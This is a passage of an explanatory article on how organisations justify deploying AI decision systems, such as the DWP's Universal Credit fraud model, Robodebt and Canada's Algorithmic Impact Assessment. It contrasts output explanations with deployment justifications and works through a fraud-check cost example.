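# Justifying the Decision to Deploy an AI System

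## Explaining an output and justifying a deployment

A deployment justification consists of the reasons and evidence that an organisation gives, to people who can object, for using an artificial intelligence (AI) system at all. An output explanation accounts for a single prediction, score or answer. A bank gives an output explanation when it tells a customer which entries in her credit file led its software to refuse her a loan. It begins a deployment justification when it tells its regulator why it lets software judge loan applications.

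A deployment decision is the choice to put a system into use for a stated purpose, to keep it in use, or to widen its use. This is the decision a bank defends before its regulator. The deployer is the organisation that makes the choice, whether it built the system or bought it from a developer. Public bodies now make such choices in welfare, tax, immigration, policing and child protection. Governments have created ways to document the reasons, including impact assessments, procurement records and public registers of the systems in use. Companies that build AI models publish reports when they release a model.

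### One claimant, two questions

In the United Kingdom, people who apply for Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to pick out the requests with the highest risk of fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of such tools, describes the model as a supervised classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases from examples that people have already labelled. An employee reviews the riskiest requests and approves or declines the payment, as Sam Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

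Suppose the model flags an honest claimant and she asks why. The department redacted 17 fields of the register entry on the ground that the details could help fraudsters, but suppose it told her everything about her flag: which facts about her the model used, how much weight each had, and what change would have brought her score below the threshold. Even then, she would not know why the department uses a model to choose whose request gets a second look.

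Justifying a deployment depends on different facts from explaining an output. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP weighed the scale of fraud in advances, the case for machine learning as a control, the safeguards, and the effect on claimants, including how soon they receive the money. It concluded that it had minimal concerns about discrimination and that the model remained "reasonable and proportionate". The department has also released facts that count against the model. Its most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told Members of Parliament (MPs) that the model had directly saved less than £5m over three years, and that the department's other controls had prevented far more fraud. The department would not say whether the savings exceeded the cost. Trendall reports that it acknowledged that the model refers foreign nationals more often than British ones,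 although staff reject the two groups' referred requests at similar rates. It also acknowledged that the model refers claimants aged 35 and over more often, even though those referrals are less often correct. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, thinks the small gains raise the question of whether the tool is proportionate. A spokesperson replied that the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, without saying what it was compared with, and that people always make the final decision.

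A fair-minded reader could come down on either side of this. Whichever side she takes, one claimant's score will not have settled it.

### Accountability, and two kinds of "why"

Asking someone to explain an output or justify a deployment is a demand for accountability, a word people use loosely to cover openness, good manners and competence. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it more narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, and most later writers on algorithms have adopted this definition. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

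The definition requires that consequences be possible, which for Bovens separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums punish nobody. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose penalties but still gets people redress, and an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. The definition also requires that the account go to someone in particular. Publishing documents helps a forum but does not create one. Schofield disclosed the savings figure in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending. They can call him back, but the staff who answer a claimant's helpline call cannot.

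In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), the philosopher Deborah Johnson starts from Bovens's definition of accountability and argues that the discussion of algorithms has skipped most of it. Researchers saw opacity as the problem and transparency as the solution, so they gave much less thought to who the actors and forums are and which norms the forums should apply. In her view, algorithms still lack these parts of accountability, and understanding the code better would not supply them.

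Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify. Explaining something means saying how or why it came about, while justifying an act means showing that it was right by some standard outside the act itself. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe the difference in terms of reasons. A motivating reason is the one that moved a person to act, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of acting. In their example, John suspects he has a disease that spreads through blood, and he gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. His motive fully explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting any patient at risk.

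Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent program for ranking patients who need an organ. It weighs the accepted medical factors properly, then marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. People would stop trusting it because they could see how it works. Trust can also be reasonable without full understanding. Doctors do not fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but people have good reason to take it because of the testing and the institutions behind it. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than a right to an explanation.

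They are relaxed about when the justification appears. They point out that an appeal judge weighs the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not look for what actually persuaded her. That may be good enough for a single decision, but it seems too lenient for a decision to deploy a system. An official who works out excellent reasons after the first complaint may have shown that the system should stay in use, but he has not shown that anybody thought about the matter before claimants began to bear the risk.

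### To whom institutions owe their reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) pushed the debate towards explanation. It took effect in 2018 and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers then argued at length over whether those words create an individual right to an explanation. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, believe that the right exists and that the lawyers were debating the wrong question.

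Gillis and Simons give the example of a car crash. A wheel comes off, and the driver wakes up in hospital paralysed, with a report beside the bed on the forces acting on the wheel hub and the polymers in the bodywork. The report may be accurate, but the driver wants the manufacturer, which serviced the car a month earlier, to justify itself. Gillis and Simons think much technical explanation of machine learning is like this report. They imagine Facebook offering a tool that lets users change their recorded race, home state or fondness for cats and see how their News Feed changes. Many users would feel that Facebook had explained itself, even though it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement, and Gillis and Simons suspect that Facebook would be very happy with this.

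So they would change both what institutions explain and to whom. Institutions should justify their choices about what the model predicts, which data it learns from, how staff use its output, and what the whole procedure is for. They should justify these choices mainly to a regulator, because people struggle with much simpler disclosures, and discrimination usually shows only across many cases, which no single applicant can see. A regulator also has the time, skill and legal powers that an applicant lacks.

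The GDPR already has a mechanism for justifying a deployment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which organisations must carry out before high-risk processing of personal data. Gillis and Simons read the right to explanation as covering only decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas the duty to do a DPIA also covers decisions in which people take part. The DWP passes every flagged request to an employee, so on this reading a welfare claimant might have no right to an explanation of her flag, even though the department would still have to assess the system as a whole.

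Gillis and Simons write about private companies and set aside the worry that a regulator can control an institution without being democratic. The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from that worry in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. He argues that computational systems give some people power over others, or strengthen power they already had. Good ends are not enough to make the use of power permissible. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to act, which they get from the people who authorise them. Lazar imagines a state that always acts for good ends but whose citizens cannot possibly find out whether it keeps to its procedures or its mandate. He thinks such a state could be neither legitimate nor properly authorised. His publicity requirement therefore holds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine that those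 in power are using it legitimately and with authority.

Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the people a system acts on, and above all to the wider political community in whose name it acts. They need not explain every decision as it happens, but they must be able to do so when asked. He uses "explanation" broadly, to include normative reasons as well as causes, so much of what he calls explanation is justification. He also wants an audit trail that links each decision to whoever made it, then to whoever authorised them, and finally to the public.

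Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments owe the public reasons, and asks which kind would give the public more power. She doubts that the two kinds favoured in the technical literature would do this. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to change for them to get a different result. This helps them get what they want, but they have to take the advice on trust, and the state gains some control over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to move house or seek psychiatric treatment if they want to keep their child. Full technical disclosure produces material that only experts can read, and those experts often work for the firms that sell the systems.

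She proposes replacing them with a system-level justification. Officials would publicly defend, in ordinary political terms, what the system is set up to pursue, how well its designers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses by it. Voters, legislators, protesters and the press could then reject the defence. Her strongest example is the British government's attempt in 2020 to assign school-leaving grades by formula after the pandemic stopped exams. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. A student would have learned little from being told which inputs had lowered her own grade. The public learned more when the government said it had designed the formula to hold down grade inflation and keep to past averages, because people could then connect that aim with the schools that lost out.

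The grading example slightly favours Pamuk's argument. The formula hurt the whole cohort at once and was simple enough for newspapers to describe, and the students could protest together. People flagged by a fraud model do not know one another and may not know that a model was involved. Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal depends on an engaged public and on working channels for sanctioning officials. She also says that the grading formula would have passed Lazar's test, since the education secretary had authorised it and it broke no law, and she takes this as a sign that legal and procedural standards are too weak. This understates what Lazar requires, because he too wants the value judgements inside a system on the public record so that people can object to them. They disagree about what settles the matter once the reasons are public. Lazar thinks it is largely whether officials kept to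 their procedures and mandate, while Pamuk thinks it is a political contest whose standards citizens set as they go.

None of these demands can be met if nobody wrote the reasons down. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who commission and run a system never think to record the organisational side of what they do. The paper's remedy, reviewability, comes from English administrative law, which judges use to check public decisions. They usually ask whether an official reached a decision properly, by considering what was relevant and ignoring what was not, rather than whether it was the best decision. They can do this without knowing what the official was thinking. The paper proposes that organisations keep records that allow the same kind of review of an automated process, from its conception to any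 later investigation.

The first stage they describe, commissioning, is the one that concerns a deployment justification. They want the organisation to record what the system is for, why it is needed and what part it will play, and to keep the board minutes, consultants' reports, impact assessments and contracts that discuss these matters. They do not want organisations to record everything, since too many records can hide information as effectively as withholding it. The records should be accurate, proportionate, and relevant and comprehensible to whoever will ask for them. Such a file would also deal with the problem of late reasons, because it is dated. Recording a bad reason does not make it a good one, though, and someone with the power to act still has to read the file.

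### What output explanations can do

Gillis and Simons sometimes write as though explanations to individuals were mostly a diversion, which is hard to accept for a person whose payment has stopped. If the model flagged her because of a wrong address, she needs someone to find the error this week, and a regulator's review of the whole system will not arrive in time or mention her. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes fraud-detection systems around the world that have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs.

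A challenge to individual decisions can also discredit the whole scheme that produced them. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to send out thousands of demands for the repayment of benefits. It emerged in a group lawsuit that the calculation averaged people's income, a rule that, in Lazar's words, the system "had no business applying". Explaining how the demands arose was enough to show that the scheme was unjustified, without a theory of proportionality.

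American court records suggest that this was not an isolated case. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas studied 71 federal and state court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. The results departed from the law where there were errors in translating the statute into code. Such an error affects everyone the code is applied to, and these errors came to light because individuals contested specific decisions. The dockets cannot show how common the errors are, since they include only disputes that reached a court.

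Campaigners sometimes need an explanation of a system before they can challenge its deployment. In 2021, the legal group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People set out to challenge a DWP fraud algorithm that seemed to single out disabled claimants. As Foxglove recounts in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, they first had to find out what the algorithm did. After three years, they had established basic facts, including that it gives each claimant a risk score and that staff then review the cases.

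So each kind of accountability provides something the other lacks. When someone collects the explanations of individual cases, a forum can see where to look for problems. This matters for the Universal Credit model because age is the only protected characteristic on which the DWP has been able to measure the model's effects fully. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Where the statistics are missing, individual complaints may be the only sign of trouble. A public justification, in turn, gives a claimant something to hold the department to. If the department defends the model by saying that a person reviews every referral, she can ask who reviewed hers and what they looked at.

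Explaining individual outputs and justifying the deployment are each insufficient alone. If a department only has to explain outputs, a claimant can win her appeal and be paid while the same model keeps running on everyone who did not appeal. A department that only has to justify the deployment may show that its system saves money and treats groups evenly, without ever having to tell a family that it lost its payment because of a clerical error.

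### Who decides, and how the decision goes missing

It is often unclear who should justify a deployment. A minister may set the aim, an official may sign the business case and a board may release the money, while a vendor's engineers choose what the model predicts. At a company that develops AI models, a release committee or the chief executive may make the decision. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish the managers who decide to use a system and set its specification from the developers who build it and the users who work with its output, and they expect each group to account for its own part.

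The person who made the choice is not always the one who accounts for it. In the school grades case, the education secretary had given the instructions, and the regulator, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation, developed the formula. The head of the regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. Vendors are even further from any forum. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The head of the firm that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another and so affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, no individual could have done that without going through legislatures and courts. Pamuk adds that officials often do not understand what they have bought and rely on the seller to interpret it.

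All this assumes that somebody decided to deploy the system, but a pilot, which is also a common way into a purchase, can leave no clear moment of decision. During the trial, managers can say they have not yet chosen to use the system. After a year, with staff and savings targets built around it, ending the trial looks like the decision that needs justifying. Universal Credit may soon provide a test case. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026) traces how the DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which check existing claims for fraud and error, have expanded rapidly since 2022 and will take in millions of claimants in the coming years. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for review, and said staff would make all the decisions. Claimants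 selected in a trial still have to go through a review, even if the department has not yet decided to adopt the model.

Careful wording can hide a deployment too. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be accurate, because the advances model handles requests for advances and sends them to an employee to check. But the MP received no figures, and a reader who didn't know about the model would have thought there was little to ask about.

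Software updates leave even less of a record than pilots. A supplier can add a risk score to case-management software that an agency already licenses, and caseworkers may start to rely on it without anyone at the agency having ordered, assessed or approved it. Changes to a system already in use raise the same problem. The DWP has promised to retrain the advances model because of the disparities in age and nationality. The retrained model will pick out different people, so the figures behind the present justification will no longer describe it. The department has said it will run a new fairness analysis afterwards. It would do well to record who reviewed the results and chose to continue, and when.

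## What a justification for deployment should contain

A dated file can show that somebody gave reasons before a system went live, but people may still disagree about whether they were good enough. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank whose software turns down a loan application. The bank could defend the software by its past success, by the science behind its psychometric test or even by divine providence. The applicant may reject any of these defences because she doubts machine learning, psychometrics or God.

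If the bank's standards always prevail, Binns writes, accountability may become a ritual that gives the system superficial legitimacy. If the applicant's always prevail, one person with unusual views could block even the most accurate and ethical system. He tries to resolve this with public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people may impose rules on one another only for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Even if the Pope could speak directly with God, a government could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. A deployer likewise has to defend its system, including the facts it assumes and the values it builds in, with reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Complaints must meet the same standard, so a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion cannot object on public-reason grounds when a fairer scoring system stops favouring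 him.

Binns argues that deployers should apply this test to each system even if democratic laws already meet it, because legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and a deployer that has to spell out its goals may notice it is about to break the law. Public reason still leaves many questions open. Almost everyone accepts that a welfare department should recover money it paid by mistake and should not trouble honest claimants. But they disagree about how many honest people it may trouble to find one overpayment, and they can't get that number from shared principles.

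Under a philosophical proposal known as "design publicity", the deployer publishes the system's goal, how engineers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, how well the system performs on that measure, and proof that it applies the same rules to everyone. For example, a stadium might use face recognition to keep out terrorists, and the vendor may have set the software to treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. If the vendor has to publish that choice, security experts can object that admitting a terrorist is far worse.

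Supporters of design publicity argue that if the design is justified and the operator applies it consistently, the individual decisions are justified too, even the mistaken ones. A claimant who loses money after being wrongly flagged has little reason to accept this unless the department had good grounds for using a model. To show that it did, the department should set out the problem and its size, its own legal authority, the alternatives it considered, the evidence that the system works for this task and these people, who bears the errors, the limits of use, the conditions for stopping, and who made the decision and who disagreed.

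### The problem, the law and the alternatives

In *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide for American public agencies, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) advise officials to identify a problem, measure the current situation and set a target before choosing a solution. For benefit overpayments, staff would thoroughly check a random sample of claims, because checking only those that already look suspicious would not show how common mistakes are among the rest. Canada already asks its federal departments about their reasons for automation.

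A department can easily exaggerate the problem its system would solve, for example by citing the national cost of benefit fraud to justify a model that handles only one kind of claim. It can also treat the lack of AI as the problem, and Srinivasan and Laird describe how executive orders, marketing and the wish to look modern push agencies to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a framework for US states, recommends asking the people affected what the problem is before buying anything, and listening if they would prefer a solution without AI.

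Legal authority requires a rule that lets the department make this decision by this method, and permission to reuse the data. A general power to run the programme is not enough. Srinivasan and Laird count it as a red flag if a system depends on data collected for another purpose and there are legal or ethical objections to the new use. Officials can fake this element by citing a broad power that does exist. Australia's government was entitled to recover overpaid benefits, but this did not authorise the income averaging behind Robodebt.

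Virginia requires its agencies to show that AI is the best of several options, and to analyse the costs and benefits of the others. As alternatives to AI for dealing with fraud, Srinivasan and Laird suggest simple rules that flag unusual entries, software that helps staff review claims, stronger login security, and prevention and education. A justification should also consider adding staff and leaving things as they are.

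A simple rule deserves a proper test because it is often hard to beat. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which a model using two facts about each defendant predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which used 137. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones, and it kept the simple ones because people could interpret them. Sometimes the better option involves no prediction. Courts can reduce missed hearings by reminding defendants of the date, whereas a risk score only identifies who might not turn up.

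A simple rule is also easier to debate. Wang and colleagues point to the first American rollout of Covid-19 vaccines, which prioritized people by categories such as age and occupation. A model could have ranked people by their risk of death, but the public could understand the categories, argue about them and plan around them. Health workers were vaccinated early partly because people felt they had earned it, which a prediction of mortality would not have taken into account.

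Deployers can make the comparison misleading by choosing a weak baseline, such as random selection when staff already use a rule. They can also omit the baseline, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions did when it called its model three times better at identifying fraud risk.

### Evidence that the system works

A justification for deployment should show that the system works, which many debates about AI ethics take for granted. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI controversies for harms caused by technology that failed. They found 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, broke when conditions changed after launch, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Because journalists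 supplied the database, it cannot show how often AI fails, but these causes are a good list of problems for a deployer to rule out.

The best evidence comes from testing the system on the deployer's own cases, with its own staff, and measuring the outcome it cares about. Deployers often rely instead on a figure measured elsewhere. Epic, a large American health software company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wang and colleagues report that outside researchers then measured 0.63, and that Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

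Sometimes the deployer does not test the system. The Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by international students in the UK, and classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid. According to the audit report that Raji and colleagues quote, the Home Office could not validate the results itself and started to cancel visas before asking an expert about the voice evidence. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1 and 30 per cent.

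A test may also measure the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro picks patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment will cost, but people who struggle to get treatment cost little no matter how ill they are. A fraud model trained on overpayments that staff have found has the same problem, because it partly learns where staff looked. Social scientists call this a problem of validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns the concept into questions for people deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

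A good score for the model does not show that decisions will improve, because people decide how to use its output. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5 per cent of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, mostly because they ignored the advice when they disagreed with it. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with the more accurate assistant did worse than those with the less accurate one because they put in less effort. If a department defends a system by saying that an employee reviews every flag, its evidence should show how well the employee and the model perform together.

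### A fraud check in numbers

Suppose a department pays benefits to 100,000 people and has overpaid 2 per cent of them. A vendor offers a model that flags 80 per cent of the overpaid claimants and 10 per cent of everyone else. The model flags 1,600 overpaid claimants and 9,800 people whose payments were correct, so only 14 per cent of its flags are right. If staff checked the same number of people at random, 2 per cent would turn out to have been overpaid.

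Suppose the department could instead use a simple rule, such as flagging anyone whose declared earnings do not match their tax records, and that this would pick out 70 per cent of the overpaid and 8 per cent of the others.

| Method | People checked | Overpayments found | Correct claims checked | Share of checks that find something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 11,400 | 228 | 11,172 | 2% |
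| Simple rule | 9,240 | 1,400 | 7,840 | 15% |
| Model | 11,400 | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |

The vendor can truthfully say that the model is seven times better than chance, and a critic that six out of seven flags are wrong, but neither figure is enough to decide whether the department should use it. The vendor might also truthfully advertise that the model classifies 90 per cent of claimants correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

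The cost of each check and the amount it recovers matter more. If each check takes £60 of staff time and each overpayment found brings back £600, the model recovers £960,000 for £684,000 of work, leaving £276,000. That is about £28 for each of the 9,800 people it wrongly flags. If a wrong check does more than £28 of harm to an honest claimant on average, the model does more harm than good. A clerk who quietly compares two databases may do no harm. A letter demanding six months of bank statements probably does more than £28 of harm in lost time and worry, and a frozen payment can leave someone without a home.

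The simple rule leaves £285,600, which is £9,600 more than the model, and it troubles 1,960 fewer honest people. The model finds 200 more overpayments but needs 2,160 more checks. The vendor could fairly ask the department to raise the model's threshold until it flags 9,240 people, the same number as the rule, and then count how many of them had been overpaid. If the model found many more than the rule's 1,400, the department would have a reason to prefer it.

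The harm a wrong flag does depends on what happens next, which varies widely between deployments. During the pandemic, California bought an AI system to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit. It led the state to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of which were legitimate, Srinivasan and Laird report. Its flags may well have been right far more often than the 14 per cent in the example, but claimants who were wrongly flagged lost their benefit. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

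An overall error rate can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose that a fifth of the claimants are migrants, that overpayments are equally common in both groups, and that the model wrongly flags 25 per cent of honest migrants and 6.25 per cent of other honest claimants. The overall rate is still 10 per cent, but migrants receive half of the 9,800 wrong flags. A deployer that publishes only the overall rate leaves out the figure most likely to cause an objection.

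These figures all depend on the assumed 2 per cent rate of overpayment. Wang and colleagues describe an American tool for pre-trial decisions, the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. If overpayments were a tenth as common as the department assumed, the model would make 160 right flags and 9,980 wrong ones, so fewer than one in sixty would be right. The department therefore needs to measure the rate among its own claimants through random checks, even though these find very little.

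### Limits, stopping and dissent

Evidence covers only the uses that were tested, so a justification has to say which uses are allowed and how the deployer will enforce those limits. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition at its default setting to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should require 95 or 99 per cent confidence. Raji and colleagues found that Amazon had marketed the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to raise them was in manuals users did not read. In almost half of one year's searches, Las Vegas police used photographs they themselves classed as unsuitable. A limit that exists only in a manual does little to restrict use. Software that refuses poor photographs, or a log that a supervisor reads, is better evidence that the limit will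 be enforced.

The conditions for stopping a system need a date, a figure and somebody with the power to act on them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the first review within two years of launch, and wants use to end if the benefits no longer substantially outweigh the harms. Srinivasan and Laird warn against keeping a system because of the money already spent on it. Indiana's governor kept an automated welfare system under a $1.4 billion contract while denials of applications rose by 54 per cent. Deployers usually promise to monitor the system instead of setting a stopping condition. Amsterdam did a little better with Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. In its register entry for the 2023 pilot, the city wrote that it would determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for its citizens. The commitment would have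 been firmer with a number, such as the share of flags that had to prove right.

Finally, a justification should name the person who made the decision and record who disagreed. COA, the Dutch agency for asylum seekers, ran a pilot of GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps choose where in the country to settle refugees. A report for the agency warned that some variables "unmistakably relate to the ethnicity of those involved" and created a high risk of discrimination, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. The pilot went ahead, and because the documents were confidential, outsiders could not judge whether COA had a good answer to the warning.

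*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that advice to a decision-maker is legitimate only if its justification convinces the people it addresses and whoever gives the advice has actively sought as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. An agency can appear to meet the second condition by holding a consultation after it has signed the contract. Readers can tell whether the search was genuine if the file shows what critics said, when they said it and what changed as a result.

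### Who has to prove it

Wang and colleagues complain that campaigners have so far had to show again and again that particular systems are harmful. They instead want deployers to have to justify what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues tested eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and a tool that scores families for child-abuse investigations, against seven objections. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, and conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate until the deployer has answered all seven. They suggest some of the answers themselves, such as proper trials and simpler models, and the rest follow from the objections.

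| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A trial that compares what happens to people with and without the system |
| The recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters | Evidence that the two move together, in every group affected |
| The training data differ from the place of use | A test on recent local cases, including people whom the old process never examined |
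| Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately | A comparison with a rule that uses two or three facts |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Error rates by group, with reasons for the chosen definition of fairness |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | A budget that includes explanations, reviewers and corrections |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Repeated tests after launch, and inputs that are hard to manipulate |

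The evidence for a blanket presumption is weaker than it may seem. Wang and colleagues did not sample the eight systems at random but chose consequential, well-documented ones, and they drew the objections from past controversies. For one of the systems, a life insurance model, the evidence on all seven points is only partial or circumstantial. A better reason to put the burden on the deployer is that it has the data, the contract and the staff needed to run the tests, while critics usually have none of these.

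The fraud model in the example does not quite fit the definition, because it looks for overpayments that have already happened. This weakens the first objection, since checking a claim doesn't change whether the department overpaid it, but the other objections still apply. Wang and colleagues say that their argument is stronger the closer a system comes to the definition, and that a system needs more justification when the stakes are higher, when people have less choice, and when it imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities. All three conditions apply to a welfare fraud check.

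Some would rule out using AI to flag possible fraud, whatever the results. The *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use*, from TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group for low-income people, says that using AI to accuse low-income people of fraud has failed repeatedly and is not a legitimate way to run a programme. The record in Michigan and California supports this view to some extent. The objection is weaker when a flag only leads a clerk to quietly review a file, because nobody has accused the claimant of anything. But a department can start treating those flags as accusations without changing the model, which is a good reason to write down the limits of use.

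### Can officials apply these standards consistently?

Two honest officials could read the same file and reach opposite conclusions, because the eight elements set no thresholds. Existing guides have the same weakness. The Data Integration Support Center's *AI Use Case Development Checklist* (2026) covers 11 dimensions, but the centre calls it "not a pass/fail instrument" and lets agencies set aside items that do not fit. The Federation of American Scientists requires benefits that "substantially outweigh" harms. In the fraud example, one official might think that £28 easily covers an hour of form-filling, while another might think it too little for a single mother waiting for her rent money.

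Agencies may also use the vagueness to exempt themselves. A California law requires a yearly inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems. The state's technology department reported none, although the Federation points to public examples of potentially worrying systems in state agencies.

Officials can still judge consistently what a file contains, even if they disagree about whether its contents justify deployment. Two reviewers will seldom differ over whether the department tested the model on its own claimants, tried a simple rule, or published error rates by group. Srinivasan and Laird advise agencies to adopt rubrics and to name in advance the findings that would rule a system out, which leaves less room to adjust the standard after seeing the results. Publishing decisions would help with the remaining disagreements, since an agency that gives less weight to delayed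 payments than another agency does would have to explain why.

Some disagreement will remain even after a deployer gives its justification. According to an account of Amsterdam's project on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, de Koning saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart thought it endangered the rights of welfare recipients in a way that no technical improvement could fix. A reasonable person could accept either reason, so public reason cannot settle the disagreement. It can at least require the city to answer de Zwart in terms that he and other opponents could accept.

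### The system already in place

Another objection is that only the new system has to meet these demands. Caseworkers follow hunches and agencies apply untested rules without having to file a justification. In the medical version of this argument that Buijsman sets out, doctors often cannot explain their decisions, so it seems odd to demand explanations from a machine that is right more often, and patients may suffer if hospitals reject it. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, accepting that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that interest groups can get their favoured categories written into the official rules.

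The objection is sound, but the deployer still has to produce evidence. Anyone who says that the old process is worse needs figures for its errors and the harm they do, and so does a critic who would rather keep the caseworkers. Suppose that caseworkers now refer 6,000 claimants a year on instinct, and that the department has overpaid 300 of them. They make 19 wrong referrals for every right one, while the model makes about six. But the model wrongly flags 9,800 people, and the caseworkers wrongly refer only 5,700. If a caseworker's referral means a phone call and a flag from the model freezes the payment, the model may do much more harm although it is more accurate. If the referral freezes the payment and the flag means a phone call, the department should have to justify keeping the caseworkers.

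Even after a fair comparison, there is some reason to hold the new system to a higher standard. An error in a model recurs in every office that uses it, whereas one caseworker's prejudice affects only her own cases. A department can also find it hard to return to the old process once it has reassigned the caseworkers.

Many agencies have never measured the old process, and they should do so before launch. The department could draw 5,000 claims at random, record which of them the caseworkers, the simple rule and the model would each have picked, and have staff who don't know which were picked check every claim. About 100 of the claims would contain an overpayment, which is enough for a rough comparison of all three.

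## Canada's scored impact assessment

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, proposed that public agencies study the likely effects of an automated decision system before acquiring it. It took the idea from environmental assessment, in which a government studies how a road or dam would affect its surroundings before building it. Under the proposal, an agency would assess its own system, let outside researchers examine it, publish the results and invite public comment. People could then challenge an assessment they thought inadequate.

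Canada's federal government soon had an assessment with the same name and some of the same parts. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that works for the committee of cabinet ministers overseeing how the government is run. The directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a work permit or a benefit claim.

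Canada left out AI Now's public comment period and open access for researchers, and added a score that places each system at one of four impact levels. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt and who must approve the launch.

### From answers to an impact level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official page, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Each answer carries points.

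| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
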